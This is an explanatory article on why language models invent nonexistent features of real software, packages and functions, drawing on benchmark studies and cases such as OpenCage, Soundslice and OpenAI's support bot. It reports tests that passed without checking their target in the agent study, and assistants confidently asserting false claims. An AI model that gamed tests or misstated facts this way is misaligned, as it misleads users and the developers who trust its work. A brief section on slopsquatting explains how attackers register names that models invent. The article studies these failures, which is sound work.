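# Why language models invent plausible but nonexistent features of real software products

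## What counts as an invented feature?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes describe features that a real software product does not have. In a made-up case, someone who edits video at home asks a chatbot how to import an old project from a rival program. The chatbot tells them to open the File menu, choose Import, then "Project from Another Editor", and tick "Keep transitions" in the window that opens. The File menu does have an Import command, but it accepts only video, sound and still images, and no release of the program has ever opened another editor's projects.

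Researchers call this a hallucination, which is a statement that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in the world or in the material the user supplied. An invented feature is a hallucination in which the model attributes to a real product a capability, control, function, parameter or setting that the product lacks. The steps are believable because many video editors do import projects from their rivals, and File > Import is where a user would look. A category prior is the expectation that a product has a feature because products of its type usually do. People rely on such expectations too, and they are mostly right. The chatbot could instead have given an abstention, a reply that it does not know or that the command may not exist.

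Programmers encounter the same problem with APIs and packages. An API is the set of functions and parameters through which other programs use a piece of software. A package is a bundle of code that developers install by name from a public registry.

### Where a model's product knowledge comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the computation. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that its developers adjust during training.

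*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes training in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge quantity of unlabelled text by learning to give the actual next token a higher probability. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on instructions paired with good answers to make it behave more like an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's preferences between replies to train the model to produce replies people like. One weakness of supervised fine-tuning, according to Gao and colleagues, is that the examples don't explicitly show which tokens must not appear, so training can reinforce a wrong token that appears often.

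The model has only its weights to draw on, not a table of products and their features, and its training text covers some products far better than others. A famous program has manuals, tutorials and years of forum threads, while an obscure one may have a single help page. Coverage is worst for software that never appears in public, and Gao and colleagues note that hallucinations are more likely with private code and proprietary APIs, where the model has seen too little.

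Coverage is also uneven over time. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) observe in *LibEvoBench* that training text mixes code and documentation from many versions of a library, and that training compresses all of it into one set of weights with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Qwen family on three widely used Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Accuracy was nearly flat across versions for functions that had stayed the same, but fell towards the latest releases for functions that were new, altered or absent in some versions. Even the strongest models were 7 to 10 points less accurate on this second group. Naming the required version in the prompt did not measurably help, but adding the relevant documentation raised accuracy in choosing the right call by 10 to 20 points.

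Cipollone and colleagues argue that, at least for code, a model's weights matter no less now that many assistants can search the web or open a manual before they answer. An agent writes hundreds of API calls per file in a single pass, they say, and consults documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. It does not recognise one when a familiar function has since changed.

### Applications, libraries and packages

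A model can invent part of an application, part of a library or an entire package. In an application, it can make up a menu item, an import format or a setting, as in the video editor above. For libraries, *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the example of code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`, a nonexistent module of a real library. Dasu and colleagues also asked models for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package name that does not appear on npm, the JavaScript registry. The largest model they tested supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

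Applications are the main subject here, but they are the level with the fewest measurements because packages and functions are easier to check automatically. A computer can check a package name against a registry. It can check a function by running the code, since Python stops with a particular error when a module, function or parameter is missing. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) count what they call "imaginary features" from four such error types. Cipollone and colleagues installed each of 29 library versions, listed its functions and compared the list with the official documentation. A program could then grade answers to about 125,000 test items by looking them up in that record.

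Menus have no record to check against, so somebody has to open the right edition of the program on the right operating system and look. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) had 16 people attempt tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from GPT-4, and the experimenter compared the replies by hand with a reference solution prepared in advance. A screenshot of one hallucination shows a reply directing the user to Add Animation, then More Motion Paths, then a "zigzag" option that the researchers say did not exist in the software.

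Zigzag does exist in at least one edition of PowerPoint. Indezine's *Motion Path Animations in PowerPoint 2016 for Windows* lists it in that dialog. Microsoft's *Animation effects available in PowerPoint for the web*, which covers the browser version, doesn't list motion paths at all. The participant reported that the menu name "was not there in my application", which may well have been true of their copy. But the reply was right about PowerPoint for Windows, so the study's clearest example of an invented menu item is probably real.

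Automatic checks can also mistake real features for invented ones. Cipollone and colleagues found that `torch.Size` was part of PyTorch's public API from the earliest releases, but the official documentation omitted it until version 2.4 in July 2024. A checker that relied on the documentation alone would have flagged it as invented. Some Python functions also accept named parameters that their signatures do not list, so a parameter that looks invented may work. These problems are small compared with those of checking menus, but they are a reason to require evidence before concluding that a feature does not exist.

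### Bugs, retired features and other editions

Some wrong instructions are ordinary errors rather than inventions. To tell the two apart in code, Dasu and colleagues ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. Suppose a model writes quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, with a wrong boundary in the step that splits the list. This is an ordinary error, because the program is still quicksort after the debugger corrects the boundary. Importing `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` can't be repaired this way because the import itself has to be removed, and Dasu and colleagues class it as a hallucination.

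The test also works for applications if one imagines a perfect proofreader who has the program open. DaVinci Resolve, a video editor from Blackmagic Design, can generate subtitles from a soundtrack. *DaVinci Resolve "Studio Only"*, a University of Texas guide for users of its editing rooms, lists the command under Timeline > AI Tools > Create Subtitles from Audio. If a reply placed that command in the File menu, the proofreader could fix it by correcting the menu path. The command exists, so the mistake is an error and not an invented feature. Correcting the path would not fix the made-up case at the start, because that program cannot open a rival's project from any menu.

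Some cases are borderline, such as when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the job. Dasu and colleagues count this as an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model describes behaviour that the function does not have. A model can likewise invent a capability for a real control in an application. If the chatbot had directed the home editor to the real Import command and described it as opening projects from other programs, that capability would be invented even though the command exists.

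Other researchers draw the boundary differently, so two papers can report quite different hallucination rates partly because they count different things. Miranda-Pena and colleagues exclude syntax errors, which they compare to grammatical mistakes, but they count a wrong data type passed to a real function, because it contradicts the library's own definition. The debugger test would class many of those cases as plain bugs, because fixing them means keeping the function and changing the value. Gao and colleagues use a wider definition that includes plausible code that will not run or does not match the request, and they list separating hallucinations from ordinary mistakes among the field's unsolved problems.

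Retired features are a harder case for the debugger test. Premiere Pro, Adobe's video editor, once had a tool for making titles called the Legacy Titler, and in Adobe Community's *FAQ* (2017) an Adobe employee told users to find it under File > New > Legacy Title. By November 2022 a user could no longer see the item, and another employee explained on Adobe Community (2022) that Adobe had retired the tool in version 23.0 and that people should use the Essential Graphics panel instead. According to a later Adobe Community post, Adobe then removed that panel in version 25.0 and split its functions between a Properties panel and a Graphics Templates panel. If a chatbot recommends the Legacy Titler to someone with the current version, the answer fails the test just as an invention does, because the proofreader has to replace the tool itself. But the model reproduced an instruction that was correct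 for years rather than making one up.

So we also need to check whether the product ever had the feature. When Cipollone and colleagues grade answers, they label one "anachronistic" if the function exists in another version of the library and "unknown" if it appears in none of the versions they tracked. They separately count real functions that are the wrong choice, and this was the most common mistake, more common than fabrication. They tested three of the best-documented Python libraries, though, so the mix may be different for a little-known application.

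Models often rely on outdated knowledge. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who found that models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites 37.4% for GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Maintainers advise against using a deprecated function, but unlike a removed one, it may still run. Counting these cases as inventions would badly inflate the total.

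Some features exist only for some customers. Creating subtitles from audio in DaVinci Resolve requires Studio, the paid edition. According to the University of Texas guide, anyone who tries it in the free edition gets a message instead and will have to find a computer with Studio. The reply gives the correct steps for a real feature, so its error is one of omission: it leaves out the condition "if you have Studio". The edition that Apple distributes does not support some external control panels, according to the App Store's *DaVinci Resolve* page. The same page lists seven releases between 10 June and 8 October 2026, and the June release added a section for editing photographs. A person still using the previous version could easily mistake a correct description of that section for a hallucination.

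Users can also mistake an invented feature for a difference between software versions. When they could not apply the assistant's instructions, six of the 16 participants in the study by Khurana and colleagues wondered whether it had failed to take their version of the software into account. That guess is reasonable and sometimes right, but a user who cannot find a button has no quick way to tell whether it moved, costs extra or never existed.

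Whether a feature exists can also change over time. Dasu and colleagues point out that a fictional package may later become real, since anyone can register its name, and an attacker may do so precisely because models keep recommending it. Application developers can likewise add a missing command in the next release. A feature should therefore count as invented if no edition or release up to the day of the model's reply had it.

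## Which cases are documented?

OpenCage, a German company, sells a geocoding API, which converts addresses and place names into latitude and longitude. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, some new customers began to write on the sign-up form that they had heard of the company from ChatGPT. OpenCage's staff were delighted until they noticed that many of these customers made only a handful of requests on the free trial and then stopped, which was unusual for trial users. The staff wrote to some of them, and a few replied that the service hadn't worked.

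ChatGPT recommended OpenCage for locating a mobile phone from its number alone, and supplied Python code to do it. OpenCage had never offered this feature and says it is technically incapable of doing so. This is an unusually clear case of invention, because no old release or paid edition could have had the feature. According to The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT*, the prompt "reverse phone number lookup script", which doesn't mention OpenCage, was enough to produce code that tried to contact the company's servers.

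The company could not build the feature, and people were writing to its support staff every day to ask why the lookup didn't work. Co-founder Ed Freyfogle published a blog post explaining the problem, partly so that staff could refer people to it. About a week later, The Decoder's reporter could get ChatGPT to produce the script only by adding "opencage" to the prompt, and suggested that OpenAI might have fixed the error. The result could also be due to chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next and the article doesn't say how many times the reporter tried.

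### A falsehood that people told first

Freyfogle has no doubt that the cause was YouTube tutorials claiming that a simple Python script could locate phones using OpenCage. The tutorials had already led OpenCage (2022) to publish a denial in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The post explains that the script uses a library to turn the calling code at the start of the number into the name of a country, so that +91 becomes India. The script then sends "India" to OpenCage, which correctly returns the coordinates of a point near the middle of the country, and people got angry because they expected to find the phone there.

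If ChatGPT learned from these tutorials, it was repeating a false claim made by people, and a category prior had little to do with it. The circumstances fit this explanation, since the tutorials made the claim before ChatGPT did, about the same company and task, and also provided a Python script. A category prior would be a strange source for this feature, because OpenCage says that nobody can derive a phone's location from the name of a country.

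The evidence for copying is still circumstantial. OpenCage could not inspect ChatGPT's training data, and the videos would have had to reach the model as text, perhaps through transcripts or copies of the script on code-sharing sites. At the time, someone could easily have compared ChatGPT's script with the tutorials' step by step, or asked ChatGPT for a phone lookup that used one of OpenCage's competitors. If ChatGPT had attributed the same ability to the competitor, the OpenCage tutorials would be a weaker explanation. Neither OpenCage nor The Decoder reports trying either check, but copying is still by far the most likely explanation.

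A script like the one in the tutorials would also pass the automatic checks that researchers use on code. It calls a real function and gets a correct answer to its query, and only the description of what the code achieves is false.

Freyfogle says the videos had brought OpenCage a handful of frustrated sign-ups, and that ChatGPT made the problem several orders of magnitude bigger. He gives no counts, so this is an impression, but the two sources do reach people differently. A person has to find a bad tutorial and decide to trust it, whereas ChatGPT mentioned OpenCage to people who had never heard of it.

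### Conventions from other products

An older version of *Writing data*, a documentation page for Instant, a database service for app developers, told them to use `update` both to change an entry and to make a new one. The page listed no `create` action, but language models kept writing `tx.create`. Niki, who had worked on Instant, described the problem in *Gaslight-driven development* (2025).

Instant responded by adding `tx.create`. The current documentation presents it as the way to make a new entry, and `update` still makes one if none exists, so code written in either style now runs. The change probably took little work, because it only gives a second name to something the software already did. Instant has also written a file of rules explaining how the service works, which developers can add to a project for their coding assistant to use.

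Niki's explanation is that the models had seen millions of other APIs and were suggesting what any developer would think of first. This is a category prior applied to a library, and it is convincing because separate commands for creating and updating records are among the oldest conventions in database software. But the prior's effect is hard to isolate, because the model could have picked up the word "create" from Instant's old documentation or from the user's request. The documentation said that developers should use `update` "to create entities", and a developer who wants a new entry will probably ask an assistant to create one. A service whose documentation and users all said "add" would make a better test.

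ChatGPT told users that Soundslice, a website for learning, playing and editing sheet music, could import ASCII tablature and play it back. ASCII tablature is guitar notation typed in ordinary keyboard characters, with a row of dashes for each string and numbers for the frets. Soundslice had never supported it and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised that it did. The site does have a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can edit and play back, and its founder, Adrian Holovaty, watches the error logs for images that scan badly. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), he describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature in those logs. The uploads puzzled him for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told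 him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it.

Holovaty told 404 Media that about 5 to 10 of these images had arrived each day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total. PC Gamer's *'Gaslight-driven development'* repeated the daily figure. He saw three options: tolerate the frustrated users, cover the site in banners contradicting ChatGPT, or spend a few hours building the feature. He thought the banners would be excessive, so he built an importer and changed the wording in the scanner to tell people about it. Willison (2025) remarked on his link blog that this was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch ChatGPT. Holovaty was happy to add something useful but felt that misinformation had pressured him into it. He believed no company had done this before.

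He gives no cause for the invention. A reasonable guess is that the model relied on a category prior, attributing the feature to Soundslice because other guitar programs have it. Guitar Pro offers it under File > Import > ASCII, and TablEdit's *Import ASCII* describes a nearly identical command. Soundslice's *Importing notation files* says that the site opens files from Guitar Pro and two similar programs, so a model that had learned this could easily have inferred that it imports ASCII too. Not every notation program has the feature, though. *Proposed Feature*, a post on the MuseScore forum, proposes adding the same import to that notation program, which apparently lacked it. A news report, *ChatGPT made up a product feature out of thin air*, attributes the invention to thin training data, but as a general explanation of how language models behave, not as a finding about Soundslice.

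The conversations suggest another explanation. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT had produced the tablature in many of the screenshots. Someone who has just received tablature will want to hear it, and a text reply can't play it, so the natural next step is to name a website that can. On this account, the request created the need for the feature, and the model's knowledge of Soundslice mattered mainly because it supplied the name. Both explanations may be right. Asking ChatGPT what Soundslice can import, in a new conversation without tablature, would have helped to distinguish them.

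In a case from May 2026, ChatGPT generated a fake screenshot of a real program. A customer asked Andy Brice, who develops Easy Data Transform, a program for reshaping tables of data, to bring back the time zone conversion that the customer believed version 1 had offered. The program had never converted time zones. The customer attached a screenshot with "Easy Data Transform v1.11.2" in the title bar, but Brice did not recognise the software it showed, so he searched for a company passing off its product as his. The customer then told him the picture came from ChatGPT. According to Successful Software's *Support is wild in an age of AI* (2026), some of the menus, input types and transforms in the picture were correct, but the icons showed that it was fake.

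The screenshot was so misleading because screenshots are normally good evidence that a menu item exists. The customer even explained the missing feature by supposing that Brice had removed it. Brice also asked Microsoft's Copilot how to do one-hot encoding (turning a column of categories into several columns of ones and zeros) in his program. Copilot's answer relied on four supposed transforms, but only one, Split Col, was real. The latest version of the program can do both tasks, though Brice doesn't say whether the chatbots were the reason.

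He doesn't suggest a cause either. Time zone conversion is an ordinary feature to want in a data tool, so a category prior fits this case as well as it fits Soundslice. The mixture of right and wrong details suggests that ChatGPT and Copilot both had some information about the program. They filled in the rest with features such a program might well have.

### Chatbots on their makers' own products

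A company's own support bot should do better than this, because the company can give it the documentation. In October 2025, ZDNET journalist Tiernan Ray found that the ChatGPT app on an iPad Pro froze whenever he enlarged its window. The same thing happened on a second iPad. The automated support chat in the app's Help Center suggested restarting the app and then reinstalling it, but neither helped. The bot then told him to report the bug from inside the app, through an option called "Report a Problem" or "Send Feedback" in the account or help menu, and said this would send logs to the developers and could speed up a fix.

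The app had no such option. Its "Report" command was for flagging conversation content such as violence or self-harm. When Ray pointed this out, the bot replied that he was right. He then emailed OpenAI's support address and received the same advice from another automated system, which also conceded the error when he objected. He then contacted a human spokesperson, who confirmed that OpenAI had no dedicated way for consumers to report bugs in the app. The article discloses that ZDNET's parent company was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, but the spokesperson's confirmation means that the central fact does not depend on Ray's word.

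The fault was still there in the last version Ray tried, and his only workaround was to avoid maximising the window. OpenAI said it was working to make its automated support more accurate. When Ray tested the bot again, it told him at the start that the app had no way to report a bug and asked for a description that it could forward to the developers.

He points out that bug reporting is standard in most software, which is the best argument for a category prior as the cause. The real "Report" command may also have contributed, if the model took its name and gave it a wider purpose. The bot may also have been repeating a mistake in OpenAI's own support material. The chat and the emails gave almost the same instructions, down to the remark about logs, and OpenAI (2025) had explained a few weeks earlier that its chat, email and voice support run on the same components. The second wrong answer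 is therefore weak evidence that the model would invent the option afresh each time.

The spokesperson spoke only about the present, so an earlier release of the app could have had the option. Ray mentions no such release, however, and it is more likely that the model invented the option.

Company support bots have also made up policies, including the login rule at the coding-tool maker Cursor that Fortune reported, but Ray's case is about the product itself. In a later exchange, OpenAI's support made the opposite error and overlooked a real offer. In April 2026 OpenAI accepted Vladimir Iglovikov, who maintains an open-source image library, into a programme for open-source developers and offered him six months of ChatGPT Pro. When he tried to activate it, he got a message that the promotion was unavailable on his plan. Support then said that the only active promotions related to Codex, OpenAI's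 coding tool, were for business users and students. After Iglovikov quoted OpenAI's own description of its open-source fund, the next reply acknowledged an open-source programme with its own terms.

In *OpenAI's Support Is an AI* (2026), Iglovikov concludes that he was writing to a machine, mainly because a later reply mentioned automatic review "by our system". That phrase could refer to the applications rather than the emails, but the vague, repetitive answers make his conclusion likely. Although the case involved an offer rather than a software feature, a simple habit of agreeing that things exist can't explain a reply that denied the existence of a real offer.

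Assistants can also be wrong about what they are. In a video that spread in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode said that its underlying model was GPT-6, then insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1. The older model could pass questions to stronger ones but had not done so in the video. This is at most a borderline case of an invented feature, because GPT-6 is real and the voice mode may sometimes have been able to call on it. Landymore doesn't say whether the user had mentioned GPT-6 first, which would matter for judging the cause.

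### How companies find out

All these inventions came to light through luck. OpenCage asked new customers how they had heard of it. Soundslice's users uploaded pictures of the conversations that had misled them, and Brice's customer attached the fake screenshot. The person OpenAI's bot misdirected was a technology journalist. Someone who looks for a menu item, doesn't find it and gives up leaves nothing for the developer to see. Even Holovaty's count probably covers only part of the problem. ChatGPT had told people to import text, but Soundslice had no place to put it, so the logs recorded only those who thought to try the image scanner.

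Niki similarly argues that developers who use an API wrongly tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and correct their code, and that the company may never learn they had a problem.

None of these cases shows how often models invent features, because nobody knows how many people asked about the products. Holovaty couldn't see how many people had asked ChatGPT about Soundslice or how many got correct answers, so his 150 to 600 uploads might have come from a thousand conversations or a hundred thousand. The rate is also unknown in a related case from October 2026, when 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had been sending people with technical problems to its newsroom for help. The outlet had received dozens of messages that looked AI-written over several months, but EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) notes that 404 Media did not estimate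 how often this happened.

The cases are also a poor guide to which companies have the problem. OpenCage, Soundslice and Easy Data Transform all have a founder or developer who handles users' problems personally and writes a blog. A large software company may receive many more complaints about nonexistent menu items, which its support staff close without anyone writing about them publicly.

A subtler bias, which affects the question of cause, is that believable inventions are bound to dominate a collection like this one, even if models also produce plenty of absurd ones. People act on an invented feature only if they believe in it. If ChatGPT had told guitarists that Soundslice could physically tune their instruments, nobody would have signed up, and Holovaty would have seen nothing in his logs. OpenCage is only a partial exception, because its engineers knew that the phone lookup was impossible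 but the customers who signed up for it did not.

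## How often do models invent functions and packages in ordinary coding?

Unlike the companies in the documented cases, researchers who study code can calculate how often models invent functions and packages. They give a model thousands of programming tasks, keep every answer and use a program to check whether the names in it exist. The tasks can be completed with real tools, and nothing in the requests suggests a nonexistent one. Benchmarks with planted premises, such as Dasu and colleagues' requests for nonexistent packages, test how models respond to a false premise.

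### How the checking works

A model's answer may name a package to install, a module to import from it, a function to call from that module and parameters to pass. The checker parses the code to extract these names, then looks up the packages in npm or PyPI (the Python registry) and the functions in a list of the library's contents. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) check parameters with a stub, a dummy function that accepts the same parameters as the real one. They count a call as valid if it fits the stub.

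False alarms are common, and they matter because the rates of invention are low. Many Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. Developers install PyYAML, for instance, but write `import yaml`, so a checker that looks for a package called "yaml" may flag correct code. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) first counted 1,394 invented packages in the answers of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked the names again and removed 296, about a fifth. Of those, 189 were the import names of real packages, and 51 belonged to packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list.

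The checker can also miss an invented package if someone registers the name before the lookup, because the lookup will then find it. Churilov therefore compares the date each package first appeared with the date the model wrote its name.

### Invented packages

The largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025), tested 16 models from 2023 and early 2024. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. A model wrote the rest by turning descriptions of widely downloaded packages into coding requests, so a suitable package existed for each of these requests. The tested models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist.

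OpenAI's models invented packages much less often than the open models did. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.59% of the packages it named, GPT-4 4.05% and GPT-3.5 5.76%. The 13 open models averaged 21.7%, and the lowest rate among them was DeepSeek 1B's 13.63%.

Models often invent the same package name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never reappeared in 39%. A name that appears every time is probably not a chance pick among the possible next tokens, because the model must be giving it a high probability. Consistent with this, restricting the models to their most likely tokens slightly raised the rate of invention. Chance still plays a part, since the rate also rose when the researchers increased the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens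 more random. At the maximum temperature, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 invented 8.9%.

The models could often identify invented package names when asked about them directly. Three of the four models tested this way correctly classified names as valid or invalid Python packages more than 75% of the time, even for names from their own code. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid.

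Most of the invented names were not misspellings. Spracklen and colleagues measured how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each of 76,489 invented Python package names into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, and 48.6% needed six or more. Just 133 of the names had belonged to packages that PyPI no longer carries. Of the invented names, 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages. Models may have confused the two languages in some of these cases, but npm lists millions of names, so some matches are probably coincidences.

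Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The models answered without searching the web or running their code. The table gives the share of package mentions that were invented, the share of all answers that contained at least one invented package, and the share of prompts for which the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Invented mentions | Answers with an invention | No usable code |
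|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five models by one measure and best by the other. It returned no code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may also have affected its score.

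Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently, which weakens the comparison. Churilov took them from install commands and imports in the code. Spracklen and colleagues found install commands in only 7% of the output, so they also asked each model, twice per sample, to list the packages the task needed. This produced nearly four names per code sample, whereas Haiku's code in Churilov's study contained fewer than one on average. A model asked to list packages may name some that it wouldn't have used in the code. Churilov's method might therefore have given lower rates for the 2024 models, so models may have improved less than a direct comparison of the rates would indicate, or even got worse.

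All five models invented packages more often in response to prompts based on package descriptions (about 5% on average) than in response to Stack Overflow questions (between 2% and 3%). Churilov suggests that this is because artificial prompts differ more from the models' training text. Another possible reason is that a prompt based on one package's description calls for a specialised tool, and a model that hasn't learned the tool's name can easily make one up from its purpose.

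Some invented names follow the conventions of a real family of packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which does not exist, in the same answer as `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, which does. Both names combine "exporter" with the kind of data and where or how to send it. This resembles a category prior, but the expectation comes from one supplier's naming habits rather than a whole type of product. Churilov published only examples that an attacker could not register, so they are not a random sample.

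All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differed from a registered package's name by one character. That is a much higher share of near misses than Spracklen and colleagues found. Churilov offers two explanations for the shared names but tested neither. The models may have learned informal package names from the same tutorials, or they may have extended the same naming convention too far.

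Small models are much less reliable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 63.1% of the Rust packages that Qwen-1.5b recommended did not exist. In Go, where a package's name is usually a web address, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses that small models produced were invented. The models had learned that Go packages are usually kept on GitHub, but they often made up the rest of the address.

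Invented package names are also a security risk. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone finds names that models tend to invent, registers one and publishes malicious code under it. A developer who gets the same name from a model and runs the install command then downloads the attacker's code. Registration is free, and Churilov estimates that querying the models on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160. Names that models invent on every run are the most useful to an attacker. Of the 2,282 names that the models he tested invented in April 2026, 25 had been registered by early November, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers out. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that period. The study detected no effect from this, but it could have detected only a large one.

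### Functions that appear rarely in training data

Models rarely make these errors with popular packages. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examines code from real ChatGPT conversations, found that none of the module names occurring in hundreds of snippets were invented. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of popularity directly with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that use Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each task sets up a connection to a service, describes the next step in a comment and stops just before the function call, which the model has to write.

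They counted how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.66% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times, but for only 38.58% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. The other 11 models showed the same pattern, with the rate for the smallest version of Google's CodeGemma falling from 79.51% to 4.49%.

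These models are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. Rare functions might also be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Jain and colleagues allowed for one of these by choosing functions with a similar mix of required parameters in each group. The Stack v2 is only a guide to GPT-4o's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Even so, the gap is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain.

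GPT-4o called nonexistent functions in over half of its failures on rare functions, or about a third of all the rare-function tasks. In a third of the failures it chose the right function but called it incorrectly, and in the rest it chose a different real function. But in PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, Cipollone and colleagues found that models chose the wrong real function more often than they invented one. The two studies suggest that a model tends to confuse real functions in a library it knows well and to invent them in one it hardly knows. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the studies used different models and tasks.

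A model can invent a function by turning the request into a name in the library's usual style. In one task, the comment was "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", and CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

Jain and colleagues then added documentation to the prompt, always drawn from the correct page. Without it, 41.80% of the calls written by StarCoder2-3B, a small model, were valid. This rose to 52.73% when the prompt included only the function's name, and to 86.82% when it also included the list of parameters. The full page was 13 times as long and raised the figure only to 88.75%. The model therefore needed information about how to call the function as well as its name.

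Real search tools sometimes find the wrong page, so the researchers imitated this by supplying the correct page only half the time. They also tried a selective method, in which the model first wrote a call without documentation. It received documentation only if the function did not exist or if the model had given part of the name a probability below 0.8. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls.

| Documentation | Common functions | Less common | Rare | All tasks |
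|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Always, correct half the time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Only when needed | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

The results in the second row are all close to 50%, which is how often the documentation was correct. GPT-4o apparently followed whatever page it was given, even when it would have got the call right without help. The selective method avoided most of this damage because it fetched a page for only 3.41% of the common functions, compared with 50.56% of the rare ones.

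### Functions in a project's own code

A model may never have seen the functions inside a particular software project. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write unit tests, short programs that check whether a function behaves correctly, for 3,642 functions from real Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby projects. The basic setting gave the models little more than the function itself, and another gave them the whole file.

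The researchers also sorted the failures of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B by cause. In the basic setting, what they call API hallucinations accounted for 19% of all attempts in Go, 36% in PHP, 42% in Ruby and 48% in both Rust and Julia. These rates are much higher than the package rates, but the models often had to guess. In one Go task, GPT-5.2 used a field called `Occurrences`, following the convention that public fields begin with a capital letter. The project's field was `occurrences`, but the code given to the model did not include its definition.

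Providing the whole file reduced API hallucinations to 14% of attempts in Go and 36% in Rust. It made almost no difference in Ruby, and the share rose slightly in Julia and PHP. The next table divides the API hallucinations by type, in the basic setting and with the whole file. It omits a small remainder, mostly outdated functions.

| Language | Nonexistent library | Nonexistent function | Wrong parameters |
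|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 23.2% → 3.9% | 71.2% → 85.9% | 5.5% → 10.2% |
| Rust | 77.9% → 72.9% | 16.8% → 19.0% | 4.5% → 7.0% |
| Julia | 32.8% → 38.8% | 34.4% → 39.2% | 32.8% → 21.9% |
| Ruby | 76.9% → 77.5% | 19.3% → 18.5% | 3.2% → 2.8% |
| PHP | 88.8% → 92.4% | 10.0% → 6.7% | 0.9% → 0.1% |

In Go, the extra context largely fixed the imports, but the models still invented plausible methods for real types. Nonexistent libraries fell from about 4% of all attempts to below 1%, while nonexistent functions fell only from about 13% to 12%. Functions therefore rose from 71.2% to 85.9% of the failures, even though the models invented slightly fewer of them. In Rust, Ruby and PHP, by contrast, most of the failures still involved libraries, even when the model could see the whole file.

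The figures for invented libraries probably include some real ones. Le Quang and colleagues classified failures from error messages, and a project can produce the same message whether a library is invented or real but not installed.

More tests pass when a model can look around the project and run its own code. On a smaller set of tasks, the coding agent Claude Code had access to the whole project and could correct its tests. The share of tasks in which every test passed rose from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go and from 38.5% to 72.3% in Rust. Go code that calls a nonexistent function won't compile, so the agent's final tests could still have contained such a call in at most 1.6% of Go tasks. The agent may have invented functions along the way, but it could find and remove them. Passing tests were not always useful, though. In PHP, only 27.6% of the agent's tests called the function they were supposed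 to check.

### Figures for the newest models

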